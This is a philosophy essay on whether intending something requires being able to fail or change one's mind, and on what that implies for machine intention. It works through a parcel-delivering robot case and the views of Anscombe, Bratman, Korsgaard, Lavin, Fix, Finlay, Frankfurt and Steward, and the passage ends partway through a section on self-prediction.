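# Whether intention requires the possibility of failure, and what this means for machines

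## What the claim says and what counts as failure

An intention is a commitment to bring something about, and it guides the planning and action of whoever has it. A woman who intends to catch the seven o'clock train has decided to catch it, not just wished she were on it, so she sets an alarm, turns down a late dinner and looks up the platform. Philosophers of action have argued for decades over what this commitment consists of. The question now arises in law too. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) set out an approach for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, and they apply it to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider. In their view, the law can do this without treating the system as a person or as conscious.

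Some philosophers hold that nobody can intend what they could not fail to do. They take intending to involve trying to bring about one outcome rather than another, which makes little sense when only one is possible. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) reports a sceptic's puzzle about why a mere artifact should ever act of its own accord when its design specification completely fixes its purpose and function. Together, these two ideas yield an argument against machine intention.

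1. An agent intends to do something only if it could fail to do it or could change its mind about doing it.
2. A machine does only what its construction dictates.
3. Whatever does only what its construction dictates can neither fail nor change its mind.
4. So a machine intends nothing.

The conclusion does not follow without line 3, which is easy to leave unstated. The argument has the form that Berkich finds in sceptical arguments about machine agency: an agent must have some property, no machine can have it, so no machine is an agent. Such an argument succeeds only if agency requires the property and mechanism rules it out.

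Critics of line 1 look for people who intend things they are bound to do. If there are any, a machine's reliability doesn't count against its having intentions. Critics of line 2 point out that a machine's behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as its construction, and that in any sense in which construction does dictate behaviour, the same may be true of a nervous system. The opposing argument from adaptive systems is directed at line 3. A machine can do exactly what its construction dictates and still miss its target, correct itself and try another way.

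The argument depends on what "construction" means. If it means the design specification, line 2 is false of every machine that has ever broken down. If it means the parts as they are, including a worn gripper, line 2 is close to trivial and line 3 is false, because a worn gripper can make the machine drop a parcel. The sceptic can answer that the dropped parcel is a failure only by the designer's standard (what the makers wanted the machine to do), and that the machine has no standard of its own. That is a better argument, but it no longer relies on the claim that machines cannot fail.

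The "or" in line 1 means that either kind of possibility is enough, so the sceptic has to show that machines lack both. A stricter version that required both would exclude more machines, and also any person who is unable to reconsider.

Other objections to machine intention are independent of this one. In *Why Computers Can't Act*, Baker (1981) argues that forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective and that machines lack it. Her argument even relies on machines always being liable to error. In her view, a self-conscious person who thinks "I" cannot be mistaken about whom she means, whereas a machine can always get such a reference wrong.

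### Intending, acting intentionally and having a goal

"Intention" is easily confused with "intentionality", the philosophical term for being about something. A belief that room 12 is upstairs has intentionality because it is about room 12, but holding that belief doesn't commit anyone to going there.

Michael Bratman put this commitment at the centre of his theory of intentions as plans. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains, Bratman holds that an intention controls conduct, resists reconsideration, and serves as a starting point for working out means. Even a strong desire need not do any of these things. The resistance has limits, so a planner who learns that the train is cancelled should reconsider.

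People can have such a commitment well before they act on it. Donald Davidson's early theory did not allow for this, but he came to accept that someone may intend to write a book review before opening the book. McDowell (2011), explaining a distinction of John Searle's, describes a person standing at a kerb who intends to cross when the light turns green. She intends to act later while she waits, and is acting intentionally once the light changes and she steps out. She could change her mind while waiting, for example if she remembers an errand on her own side of the street.

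There is also the intention with which someone acts. In an example from *Intention in Action*, a discussion of intention and criminal law, a traveller goes to Glasgow with the intention of visiting an aunt. The visit is the final aim because the traveller pursues it for its own sake within the task under discussion. Getting to Glasgow is an intermediate goal, pursued because it serves that aim.

Even in the middle of an action, a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose job is to pump water into the cistern of a house. He learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. Most people would say he poisons the household intentionally, though he intended only to pump the water and neither wanted nor intended their deaths.

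Having a goal requires less than any of this. The essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a machine that responds to blue in its camera image and destroys blue objects. Anyone watching would say that its goal was to reduce the amount of blue in the world. That description may predict its movements well, yet it leaves open whether the robot is committed to anything or plans around anything. Daniel Dennett would see little difference between fitting such a description and having intentions. On his view, as Antony (2012) describes it, a system has intentions if its behaviour shows a pattern that makes it fruitful to credit it with beliefs, desires and intentions. Antony herself also requires real beliefs and desires, built on representations that mean something in their own right and not just to the system's users. Asked about a computer that is waiting for a signal before it executes some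 code, she replied that the wait is irrelevant and that whether the computer intends anything depends on what kind of thing it is.

So a sceptic can grant that a robot has goals and still deny that it intends anything. Showing that the robot steers reliably towards some outcome is not enough to show that it intends that outcome.

### The shopping list

The case for line 1 usually starts from the fact that intentions can succeed or fail. Each intention has a condition of success, which is met if the agent does what it intended. Beliefs have a similar condition, since they are true or false depending on how things are. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which much of the modern subject builds on, contains the standard illustration of the difference between intention and belief.

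A shopper shops from a list while a detective follows, writing down whatever goes into the basket. The two lists may end up identical, but if there is a mismatch between list and basket, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket (Michael Thompson, *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998). Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief, like the detective's list, should fit the world, while an intention is like the shopper's list, which the world should be made to fit.

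If the shopper's list has eggs on it and the basket has none, the list contains no error. In Anscombe's words, "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance". She says this holds only if the shortfall does not come from a false belief about the means or about what was possible. A shopper who buys duck eggs believing they are hen's eggs has first made a mistake of judgment. Anscombe also notes that "I am going to buy eggs" can turn out false either because the speaker was lying or because the speaker never carried out the intention. In the second case, the speaker sincerely intended to buy eggs.

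The list only partly supports line 1. It shows that an intention determines what would count as failure, but not that the shopper who holds the intention could fail. The list would set the same standard for a shopper who never forgot anything and whose shop never ran out. The argument needs a further premise to conclude that the agent can fail. This premise, the error condition, is that a principle is a standard for an agent's action only if the agent can err with respect to it.

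### A robot with a parcel

Suppose an operator sends a robot from the front desk to take a parcel to room 12, one floor up. The final aim is for the parcel to be in room 12. Reaching the lift, riding it and finding the right door are intermediate goals. Four episodes raise most of the difficulties.

- **The arrival.** The robot rides up and leaves the parcel in room 12.
- **The dropped parcel.** The gripper slips in the corridor, and the parcel never gets to the room.
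- **The broken lift.** The robot finds the lift out of order, turns round and takes the ramp.
- **The recall.** Halfway there, the operator cancels the job and the robot stops.

The phrase "not doing what one intended" can describe either an execution failure or a change of mind. In an execution failure, the agent keeps its intention but what it does falls short. An agent that changes its mind drops or replaces the intention before carrying it out. Asarnow's *On Not Getting Out of Bed* gives a clear example of each. A man hears his alarm and forms the intention to get up now, but he goes on lying there while still intending to get up. A driver at a stop sign decides to pull away, then notices a dog in the road and gives up the intention before she starts to move.

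Asarnow reserves the term "execution failure" for agents who were able to act, so it covers the man in bed but not a patient who tries to move a limb and discovers that it is paralysed. The broader definition covers both, along with the golfer who misses an easy putt. The difference matters because John Broome denies that Asarnow's narrower kind ever happens. Broome holds that an intention is a disposition to act, and that a disposition produces the act unless something prevents it. If nothing stopped the man from getting up, then he did not intend to. Asarnow replies that Broome's two premises, one about intentions and one about dispositions, are hard to reconcile. Whoever is right, the patient and the golfer still fail to do what they intended, and a robot's failures look much more like theirs than like laziness.

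The dropped parcel is then a candidate for execution failure, because nothing has cancelled the delivery and the result falls short of it. It remains to be shown, however, that the robot intended to deliver the parcel at all. When the lift is broken, the robot only replaces one intermediate goal with another. It does not fail to deliver, and its final aim does not change. In the recall, the robot abandons the delivery before finishing it, but the operator may well be the one who changed their mind. A robot that turned back by itself on finding room 12 locked and empty would be a more convincing example of a robot changing its mind.

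### Three senses of "could fail"

Only the word "could" in line 1 is still unclear. Failure is a conceptual possibility if one can describe what failing would be, a real possibility if this agent could in fact fail, and a believed possibility if the agent thinks it might fail. Human cases show that these three kinds of possibility are distinct.

If someone claims to intend "to do whatever I end up doing", nothing they could do would count as failure. It is doubtful that this person intends anything at all, which supports requiring that failure be conceptually possible. A different case is a clerk who intends to stay in her office until six and does not know that the door has jammed. Her failure is conceptually possible, since leaving early would count as failing, and she believes she could leave. Failure is not a real possibility, because she can't leave, but she still seems to intend to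 stay.

Failure can also be possible when the person does not believe it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man who intends to walk home by the shortest route and has taken a wrong turn. If he was sure of the way, he never thought he might fail, yet he already has. He can no longer take the shortest route, but his intention to take it still explains why he is walking. The reverse case can be adapted from Davidson's example of a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies and does not know whether he is succeeding. If the paper is thin enough and he presses hard enough that all ten are certain to come out, he still thinks he might fail even though he cannot.

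The argument works only if "could fail" means the same thing in lines 1 and 3. Line 1 is most plausible when it means that failure is conceptually possible, since that is all the shopping list example supports. But in that sense line 3 is plainly false, because anyone can describe a parcel that ends up somewhere other than room 12. Line 3 is arguable only if "could fail" means that failure is a real possibility, and in that sense the clerk behind the jammed door already looks like a counterexample to line 1.

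Whether failure was really possible also depends on what one holds fixed. If the world is deterministic and one holds fixed every detail of the building, the parcel and the gripper, the robot that delivered the parcel could not have failed. The same is true of a human porter, so a sceptic who holds that much fixed must deny intention to people as well as machines. If one instead allows that the floor could have been a little wetter or the parcel a little heavier, either of them might have dropped it.

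Requiring an agent to believe that it might fail distinguishes between machines. If a robot's planner assigns a three per cent chance to the lift being out of order and keeps the ramp as a backup, the robot has at least something that plays the part of a belief that its first route might fail. A cart that follows a painted line can drop a parcel just as easily, but it has nothing that plays that part.

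## Whether every standard for action requires the possibility of error

The case of the clerk behind the jammed door suggests that a person can intend what she cannot fail to do. The sceptic about machine intention has a general argument against this. An intention sets a standard for what the agent does, as the shopper's list does for the basket. Fix (2019), in *The Error Condition*, uses falling fruit and American traffic law to show how a standard differs from a law of nature. If fruit falls faster than some formulation of the law of gravity allows, the formulation is false. A driver who keeps to the left on Route 66 breaks the traffic law, but the law remains in force. So a standard leaves room for deviation, and the sceptic infers that whoever is under a standard must be able to deviate from it. Otherwise, the sceptic argues, the supposed standard would only describe what the agent does.

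The argument is good up to its last step. The traffic example shows that the law would still hold if someone broke it, but not that every driver subject to the law can break it. A driver whose lorry has a limiter set to 55 mph can't break a 60 mph speed limit in that lorry, yet the limit still seems to apply to her. The sceptic needs some reason to think that a standard applies only to those who can violate it.

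The error condition might draw support from its symmetry with the principle that "ought" implies "can". Many philosophers accept this principle, on which nobody is under a requirement they are unable to meet. Fix calls it the success condition and gives the error condition the same wording, with "I can err" in place of "I can succeed". Since "I can succeed" is plainly about what this particular agent is able to do, it is natural to read "I can err" that way too.

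### Ends read off behaviour

Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) gives the sceptic a better reason. Almost everyone accepts the instrumental principle, that people ought to take the means to their ends. Korsgaard argues that empiricists who follow David Hume in tracing a person's ends to her desires cannot explain how this principle guides anyone.

If an agent's ends are identified solely by what it does, it can never fail to take the means to them, and the demand that it take them is empty. In one of Korsgaard's examples, a woman resolves to get over her fear of roller coasters, then walks away in terror at the crucial moment. She seems to have failed to take the means to her end. But if her conduct settles what her end is, then her end as she left was to avoid the ride, and leaving was a means to it. Anything else she did would also have counted as taking the means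 to her end.

Suppose the parcel robot's end is whatever its behaviour brings about. When the parcel slipped from its gripper in the corridor and it drove on, its end was to leave a parcel in the corridor, and it did so perfectly. When it turned back from the broken lift, its end was to visit the lift and then take the ramp. No run could count as a failure, so "take the parcel to room 12" would set no standard for the robot. Something other than its performance on the day must therefore determine its end. A destination in its memory might do so, since that stays the same when the parcel falls.

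This helps the sceptic less than it seems to. Suppose engineers improve the gripper until it never slips. The destination in memory is still room 12, and a parcel left in the corridor would still be a failed delivery. The emptiness Korsgaard objects to came from how the observer assigned the end, not from the robot's reliability. Her argument supports the view that failure must be conceptually possible, meaning that we can say what it would be.

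Korsgaard herself makes a stronger claim, about what the agent itself can do. In a passage that Fix quotes, she describes imperatives as addressed to "beings who may follow them or not" and adds that a rational being must be able to disobey or resist any principle it is under.

### Three readings of "can err"

In *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, Lavin (2004) argues against Korsgaard and distinguishes several possible meanings of the error condition. A hotel porter might be told to take a parcel to room 12.

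On the logical reading, the porter is under the instruction to take the parcel to room 12 as long as some kind of action would violate it. Leaving the parcel in room 14 would violate it, so he meets this condition even if nothing could make him do that. The weak imperatival reading adds that the porter himself must be able to violate the instruction, for whatever reason. A porter who can go wrong only by misreading a smudged 12 as 17 meets this condition, even though his mistake begins with a false belief. On the strong imperatival reading, the porter must be capable of an error that is practical in its own right. He would make such an error if he knew that the parcel was for room 12 and knew where room 12 was, but still left it next door.

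Each more demanding reading implies the less demanding ones, at least on some modest assumptions, so the dispute is over which true reading is the strongest. Only the imperatival readings support the sceptic's position. The logical reading requires only that error be conceptually possible.

Lavin accepts only the logical reading. His first argument starts from constitutivism, the view that what action is determines how it ought to go. Someone adding 36 and 18 ought to reach 54, and someone dividing 36 by 18 ought to reach 2, because that is what adding and dividing are. Similarly, constitutivists say that being able to act consists partly in being able to follow certain principles, such as taking the means to one's ends, and that this is why those principles bind everyone who acts. But if being under a principle also requires being able to violate it, then being able to act consists just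 as much in being able to violate those principles. Nothing in the nature of action would then favour following them over violating them, and the constitutivist could no longer explain why anyone should follow them.

Fix turns this into a dilemma. If an agent has separate abilities to comply and to deviate, and one of them directs whatever she does, she needs to know which to use. Any answer is a further principle that she could comply with or deviate from, so she faces the same question again. The only guidance she can get has the form "do A or do not do A", which nobody can break. If she instead has a single ability to act, and both complying and deviating belong to it, its principle would have the form "do A and do not do A", which nobody can satisfy. She is not under a standard in either case.

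The dilemma is a problem only for those who derive standards from the nature of action. Traffic law gets its authority from a legislature, so the fact that drivers can break it raises no such problem. The standard set by an intention doesn't obviously come from the nature of action either, since its content depends on what the agent has decided to do. A sceptic could therefore keep an imperatival reading of intentions without solving the constitutivists' problem.

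Lavin's argument about the perfect agent is harder to avoid. Lavin imagines an agent whose will is so well ordered that it produces only correct actions. She might have turned out worse, but given how she is, her record is no accident. Lavin argues that, as she is, she cannot err. If she would go wrong in some situation that she merely happened never to face, her record would be due to luck. Yet on the imperatival readings, an agent who cannot err is under no standard. A person could then improve steadily under a standard and cease to be subject to it once she met it perfectly. Likewise, if engineers removed the robot's faults one by one, the last repair would leave it with no standard for its deliveries.

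### Competence and liability

Fix agrees with Lavin that following a standard and violating it are not on a par, but he thinks the problem is treating error as a further thing an agent can do. Gilbert Ryle had already made this point in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Anyone who can spell can also misspell, but "can" has a different sense in each case: "The one is a competence, the other is not another competence but a liability."

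Fix gives the example of a child who, by learning to walk, becomes able to trip. A rock or a goldfish can do neither. Tripping is something that can happen while the child exercises her skill at walking, not a second skill she has learned. (A clown who falls over on purpose is exercising a different skill, and for him staying upright would be the mistake.) Fix therefore separates what an agent can do, given a capacity, from what can happen when she exercises it, and counts complying as the first and deviating as the second. The dilemma then disappears, because the agent has no rival ability to choose and her single ability to act contains no contradiction.

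Fix thinks the dilemma also defeats the logical reading as Lavin states it, because that reading still treats violation as a kind of action and only moves the action from this agent to some possible agent. So Fix rewords all the readings to be about errors that can happen in someone's action, and then defends the most demanding of them. On that reading, a principle is a standard for an agent only if a basic practical error, one that doesn't derive from faulty reasoning about the facts, can happen in that agent's own action. Such errors are common. Philosophers tend to use the example of Milton's Satan, who adopts evil as his good, but Fix uses a false step. He also cites J. L. Austin's soldier, who hears "Right turn" and turns left, though he was paying attention and knows his right from his left.

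A perfect agent has no internal imperfections, which are those that express a defect in her abilities. External imperfections, which come from the rest of the world, can still make her fail. Fix imagines a sandcastle builder who has every skill the work requires. She builds further back than the water has ever reached, but an undiscovered underwater volcano erupts, and the wave washes the castle away before she can finish it. She made no mistake, and no practice or planning would have helped, but she has failed to build the castle. When she does succeed, her dependence on outside conditions doesn't make the success accidental. Fix points out that breathing depends on the presence of oxygen, and nobody concludes that people breathe by accident.

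This seems a fair answer to Lavin's worry about luck. It is less clear that the ruined sandcastle involves an error, since Lavin could say that the builder made none and that the sea stopped her. He would be right if the standard were only to do her own part as well as possible. But she intended to build the castle, and by that standard she suffered an execution failure, though a blameless one. For intentions, then, Fix's broad notion of error looks right, though it also makes his reading much easier to satisfy than the word "strong" suggests.

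Fix prefers to require that the agent itself could err, rather than that some possible agent could, because human beings are finite and the world can always get in their way. But if so, every human being meets this condition whatever they do. The condition may be true, and Fix has an account of why it holds, but it cannot distinguish people who are under a standard from people who are not. It would exclude only a being that knows and controls everything relevant to its success, and Fix doubts that such a being could have capacities at all.

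### From standards to intentions

Even if Fix is right, line 1 of the sceptic's argument doesn't follow. That line is about the particular thing the agent intends, whereas Fix's condition is about errors that can happen when an agent exercises a capacity. A person may be liable to such errors in general but have no chance of making one today. The clerk behind the jammed door is an ordinary, fallible office worker, and on another evening a fire alarm would have driven her out. At most, Fix's condition requires an agent with intentions to be liable to fail at the sort of thing it intends.

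Beliefs support the view that a standard can apply even where error is impossible. The belief that seven is a prime number could not have been false, but it is still a belief, and truth is still its standard. Perhaps a thinker must be able to be wrong about something to have beliefs at all, but that doesn't require every belief to be fallible. A sceptic who thinks that every intention must be able to fail needs a separate argument for why intentions are stricter than beliefs.

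The word "standard" also covers both conditions of success and principles that an agent ought to follow. A shopping list determines what would count as success, but it doesn't follow that the shopper ought to buy what is on it. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, considers a husband whose end is to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary and who can get one only by stealing it. He must steal to succeed, but he is not rationally required to steal, and the sensible course is to give up the plan. Korsgaard and Lavin are writing about principles that an agent ought to follow, and it is fair to ask what point such a principle has if nobody could disobey it. A condition of success doesn't need a point of that kind, because it only specifies what would count as having done the thing.

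### Finlay's doubt about the instrumental norm

Finlay doubts that there is any instrumental norm of reason. He says that a genuine norm of reason must be at least logically possible to violate, and that it must be evidently reasonable to expect people to comply with it. He revises the norm "take the means to your ends" step by step and argues that no version meets both criteria.

The crudest version of the norm says that people ought to do whatever is a means to something they desire. That is unreasonable, because a means may be beyond their powers or unknown to them, and they may need only one of several. Finlay therefore limits the norm to actions that the agent believes are necessary for the end and within her power. The norm cannot require her to succeed, because tripping over her own shoelaces in the attempt could be clumsy but wouldn't be irrational. It must also leave the husband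 free to abandon the ring. Nor can it start from desire, because someone who values world peace, and believes that only the slaughter of half the world's population would bring it about, need not stop valuing peace. Finlay's final norm concerns intentions alone. It says that anyone who intends an end, and believes that some action is necessary for it and within her power, ought either to intend that action or to stop intending the end.

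The requirement to intend the means you believe necessary to your ends is certainly reasonable, but Finlay claims that nobody can violate it. He argues that to intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about, which already includes intending whatever means are necessary. In his example, a woman wants to spot a kitten on a dark floor so that she doesn't step on it. She believes that she has to turn on the light, and she knows that doing so will startle a fish. She doesn't intend to startle the fish, because her deliberation isn't aimed at that. But as long as she believes that she must turn on the light to see the kitten, her deliberation about how to see it will be directed at turning on the light. On Finlay's account, that is enough for her to intend to turn on the light.

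Familiar examples of weak will then need redescribing. A smoker resolves never to smoke again, starting now, and later lights a cigarette. Finlay cannot imagine the smoker doing this while still intending never to smoke again. On his account, the smoker has dropped the resolution, perhaps for a new one that starts tomorrow. Likewise, the woman who turns away from the roller coaster no longer intends to ride it.

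Korsgaard holds that willing an end means making a law for oneself that also covers later occasions, so someone who always lets fear or boredom stop her never wills anything. Finlay replies that this argument relies too heavily on "always". If only constant backsliding destroys the will, a person may reasonably violate the norm quite often, as with the advice to brush one's teeth. And if following the norm is part of what acting is, no one can violate it, which was his original objection.

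Finlay's argument can be challenged. He holds that intending to do something now already involves exerting oneself to do it, so he must say that the man who lies in bed after his alarm does not really intend to get up. He also admits that people have intentions they aren't thinking about, and that someone in a rage may overlook one of these and so neglect a means she knows is necessary. This looks like a real violation. Finlay suggests that it may be a failure of memory, or that she doesn't have the intention at that moment, but neither suggestion is obviously correct. A robot could show a similar gap if its memory held room 12 as its destination and a map showing the ramp as the only route, but a software fault kept its planner from consulting either.

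If Finlay is right, however, even the logical reading of the error condition rules out an instrumental norm of reason, because violating the norm is inconceivable. Yet people still intend things and still fail at them, since someone who intends both the end and the means can be mistaken about the means or carry them out badly. Finlay keeps an everyday "ought" for such cases. Telling a traveller which train she ought to take informs her about the means to her end, without conveying a command of reason. If instrumental norms are only this, having an intention cannot depend on being under a rational requirement that one could defy.

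### Resentment and the room for failure

Philosophers have rejected entire moral theories for leaving no room for failure. *Ethics and the Possibility of Failure* (2009), a University of Michigan doctoral dissertation, argues that neither Wittgenstein's thoughts about rules nor the moral importance of having alternatives can justify rejecting them on that ground. It looks for the basis of the error condition instead in what P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, which people have towards those who treat them badly or well. It then uses the condition to argue against constitutivists, including Korsgaard.

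Korsgaard's difficulty is that if obeying the moral law is part of what it is to act, it is hard to explain how anyone acts badly. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, tries to defend a position of this kind by giving Kant's categorical imperative two roles. An agent can violate it as a rule that regulates conduct, but cannot question it as a rule that makes morality the practice it is.

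If the constraint rests on the reactive attitudes, it fits moral standards much better than intentions. It makes little sense to resent someone who could not have treated you badly. But a toddler trying to get a biscuit off a high shelf intends to get it, though she is not yet a proper target for much resentment. And an operator can say that a robot's delivery failed without resenting the robot. *Ethics and the Possibility of Failure* suggests that a similar justification might work in other areas, including practical reason and the philosophy of mind. For intention, someone would have to say which attitudes play the part that resentment plays in morality, and why we could not hold them toward a being that never fails.

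### How little a machine needs

The logical reading still holds, as long as it concerns the possibility of error rather than a special ability to commit errors. An agent is under a standard only if something would count as falling short of it, and what the agent happens to do must not determine what counts. Fix's more demanding reading adds only that errors can happen when the agent exercises its abilities, and it may also hold for finite agents.

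A machine needs very little to satisfy either reading. The parcel robot's destination stays the same when the parcel falls, so a dropped parcel counts as a failed delivery, and its gripper can in fact slip. A robot with a flawless gripper and a perfect map would be like the sandcastle builder, since a burst pipe could still flood the corridor. The logical reading does exclude a boulder whose "goal" is wherever it comes to rest, however unpredictable its path, and any machine whose goals an observer likewise assigns to match whatever it does.

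Fix's own theory rules out the robot because it is not an organism, regardless of how reliable it is. Fix holds that only organisms have capacities, and that everything else has only what he calls vulnerabilities, such as the potential to explode, which nothing can do well or badly. By his test, an organism's potential is a capacity if the organism can exercise or develop it well or badly. Deliveries can also go well or badly, so a defender of machines will want to know why the test applies only to organisms.

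Lavin (2005), in *Practical Reason and the Conditions of Agency*, rejects the assumption that practical reason requires the same things of every conceivable agent, which gives both sides a reason for caution. If he is right, a standard that binds human beings because of the kind of creature they are may not bind a robot, even one that can fail in all the same ways. The sceptic can then argue that the robot's deliveries go well or badly only by the designer's standard, and that the robot would have no standard of its own even if it often dropped parcels.

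## Whether an agent must be able to change its mind or believe it might fail

An agent that cannot fail may still satisfy the sceptic's first premise by being able to change its mind. A porter who never drops anything can decide halfway up the stairs that the parcel can wait until morning. So a sceptic who no longer claims that intention requires the possibility of failure can still argue that a machine, once started, cannot change its mind.

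Bratman's theory of plans seems to support this, since intentions in that theory are open to revision. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to take the Friday train. The decision lets her buy a cheap ticket and ask a friend to meet her when she arrives. If she reopened the question whenever she thought of it, she would waste the time she should have saved by deciding early, and her friend couldn't rely on her. But if she couldn't reopen it even after a storm had closed the line, she would go to the station for a train that wasn't running. Intentions should therefore resist reconsideration, which saves time, but still allow it when something unforeseen happens. For Bratman, how readily someone should reconsider depends on how much time and effort it takes to think again and how likely it is to help.

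*Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends* (Núñez 2019) restates, as a set of dispositions, the role that Bratman and others give to intention. Unless she gets new reasons to reconsider, a person who intends an end neither drops it nor keeps deliberating about whether to pursue it. She rules out further ends that she believes are incompatible with it, looks for suitable means, and takes them if she can. The clause about new reasons allows a change of mind but doesn't require one, so someone who would keep the end whatever she learned could have all of these dispositions.

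A man obsessed with revenge may not respond to argument. He saves money for it and turns down a job abroad because it would take him away from his enemy. Bratman's view explains why he is unreasonable, but it would be odd to say that he doesn't intend to take revenge because nobody could talk him out of it. He still revises other parts of his plan, such as where to wait and whom to bribe. An agent that couldn't do even that would hardly be planning. So planning may require an ability to revise, but that ability needn't extend to the final aim.

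A robot that turns back when it finds room 12 locked and empty looks like a machine changing its mind. A sceptic can object that it only followed its builders' instruction to deliver the parcel unless the room was locked and empty. But we could equally say that the woman who stays at home after the storm only followed a policy of taking the train unless the line closed. If the objection shows that the robot did not change its mind, it shows the same about her. The cases do differ if she had never thought about storms and had to work out what the closure meant for her trip. A robot with only a rule for locked doors can't do that, but a planner that recalculates whether a trip is still worth making can do something like it.

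### The power to refrain

Some philosophers think that acting requires being able to do otherwise. Alvarez's *Agency and Two-way Powers* (2013) characterises human agency in terms of a two-way power, which is a power either to do something or to refrain from doing it. A flame that meets dry paper has no such power, because it cannot refrain from burning the paper. Steward's *Agency as a Two Way Power* gives the example of a person who can either stand up or stay in her chair. On this view, it is up to her, at the time of action, which she does. If agency is like this, something that can only carry on as it is going never acts, and so never acts on an intention.

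Steward is replying to a dilemma that Kim Frost raised about whether a single description covers both standing up and refraining. If one does, the power has only one kind of exercise and is a one-way power. If none does, the person has two one-way powers, and many lifeless things also have several powers. One way out is to say that the same reasoning can explain either result, and that this makes the power a single power. That answer doesn't obviously favour the sceptic, because a planner that compares the lift with the ramp also has one process that can end in either.

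Harry Frankfurt described a case in 1969 in which someone seems to act without any alternative. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can make him do it, for example by directly controlling his brain, but will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt drew a conclusion about moral responsibility, but the case is equally a problem for the view that intention requires the ability to change one's mind. Jones could not have ended up doing anything else, yet he seems to have intended to do what he did, just as he would have if Black had not been there.

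Steward (2021), in *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, considers how cases like this bear on the idea of a two-way power. Defenders of that idea can reply that if Black had taken over, the resulting movements would not have been Jones's action, so Jones did have an alternative to acting. This reply preserves the two-way power, but the alternative is very slight, since all Jones could have done instead was begin to waver and lose control of his body.

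David Widerker developed a different objection. To know when to step in, Black must rely on some sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, earlier events determine what Jones does, and anyone who thinks determinism is incompatible with free action will deny that he acts freely. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still decide the other way before Black has time to react. Frankfurt's case is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks action requires an open future.

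Frankfurt later used the term "volitional necessity" for cases in which a person's own will leaves them no alternative. His example was Martin Luther, who supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the authorities told him to recant. Luther was physically able to recant, but he couldn't bring himself to do it, and he didn't want to be a person who could. Even so, he clearly intended to stand by his writings.

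According to the traditional account, Luther also said that he would not recant unless scripture or plain reason convinced him that he was wrong. So he could change his mind in the sense that matters to Bratman, because a good enough argument would have led him to reconsider. But he could not have gone either way while everything he believed and cared about stayed the same. A sceptic who says that a machine cannot change its mind might mean that it lacks either of these abilities. Many machines do respond to new information, and some people sometimes lack the second ability too.

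Volitional necessity can also stop a person from carrying out an intention. Frankfurt describes a mother who decides to give up her child for adoption and finds, when the moment comes, that she cannot go through with it, even though she has not changed her mind. She intended to do something that, given what she was like, she was never going to be able to do.

### What a deterministic machine could have done

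A common objection to machine choice is that a machine could not have done otherwise. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, answers it by describing a simple planning program. The program starts with a state of affairs and a list of actions, and collects the states it finds a way to reach. If the goal is among them, the program has a plan.

For the parcel robot, the collection of reachable places starts with the front desk. The program adds the lift and the foot of the ramp, then the upstairs corridor, which is reachable from either, and finally room 12. It does all this while the robot stands still. It has to treat basic actions, such as rolling forward, as available from the outset, because otherwise it would have nothing to search through. Suppose the program then picks the lift because it is faster. Its code and map made that choice inevitable, but the program still had to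 work out what would have happened on the ramp to make it.

Yudkowsky thinks that when people deliberate, "I could reach some state" means that a certain action would take me there if I wanted it to. On this account, a man who has no wish to die could jump off a cliff, even if it is physically impossible that he will. *Possibility and Could-ness* distinguishes this from the "could" in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which expresses a small probability. The two are easy to confuse because people usually give an action some chance of happening while they are still considering it.

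One commenter on the essay objected that Mars could then be anywhere in its orbit, since it would be somewhere else if it were different. But Mars doesn't work out what would follow from its being elsewhere, and its position doesn't depend on any such comparison, as the robot's route does. Another commenter pointed out that a search may never list many of an agent's possible actions. This seems right, and it suggests that an agent's options should include what its search would have found if it had looked further, as well as what it did find.

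Steward would reject such an account. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that to act is to settle something that was open until that moment. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature settled everything long ago, leaving nothing for any agent to settle. On this view, it makes no difference that the program marked the ramp as reachable, because the robot, given its map and ranking, had no power at that moment to take it. Adding "if it wanted" only raises the same problem about what it wanted.

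Steward accepts that her argument applies to people as well, and since she thinks there obviously are agents, she concludes that determinism is false. If so, determinism does not separate people from machines. An engineer can make a robot's behaviour undetermined by wiring its route to a radioactive source, but nobody would say that the robot was now settling which way to go. Steward requires the whole agent to settle the matter, and whether a machine could do that is a separate question. Her view is also about acting, and a person can intend something before acting, as when someone at a kerb intends to cross when the light changes. Someone who denies that robots act must therefore still show that they have no intentions.

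A machine can also be deterministic without being predictable in every way. Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) claims that a free agent's choice can't always be predicted, even with full information about her and her situation and even if she doesn't choose at random. A simple machine can defeat one kind of prediction. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that nobody can accurately tell an agent what it will do if the agent always does the opposite of what it hears. A robot with that rule does only what it was built to do, but no one can truthfully tell it its route beforehand. This limits what observers can tell the robot, but it doesn't enable the robot to depart from its program.

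### Predicting one's own choice

What an agent expects to do might matter more than what it could have done. Someone who is already certain what she will choose seems to have nothing left to decide. Isaac Levi defends a strong version of this thought in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). He holds that a person choosing between options must regard each of them as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she fully believes rules it out. He also holds that while she is choosing, she should not assign any probability to her taking one option or another.

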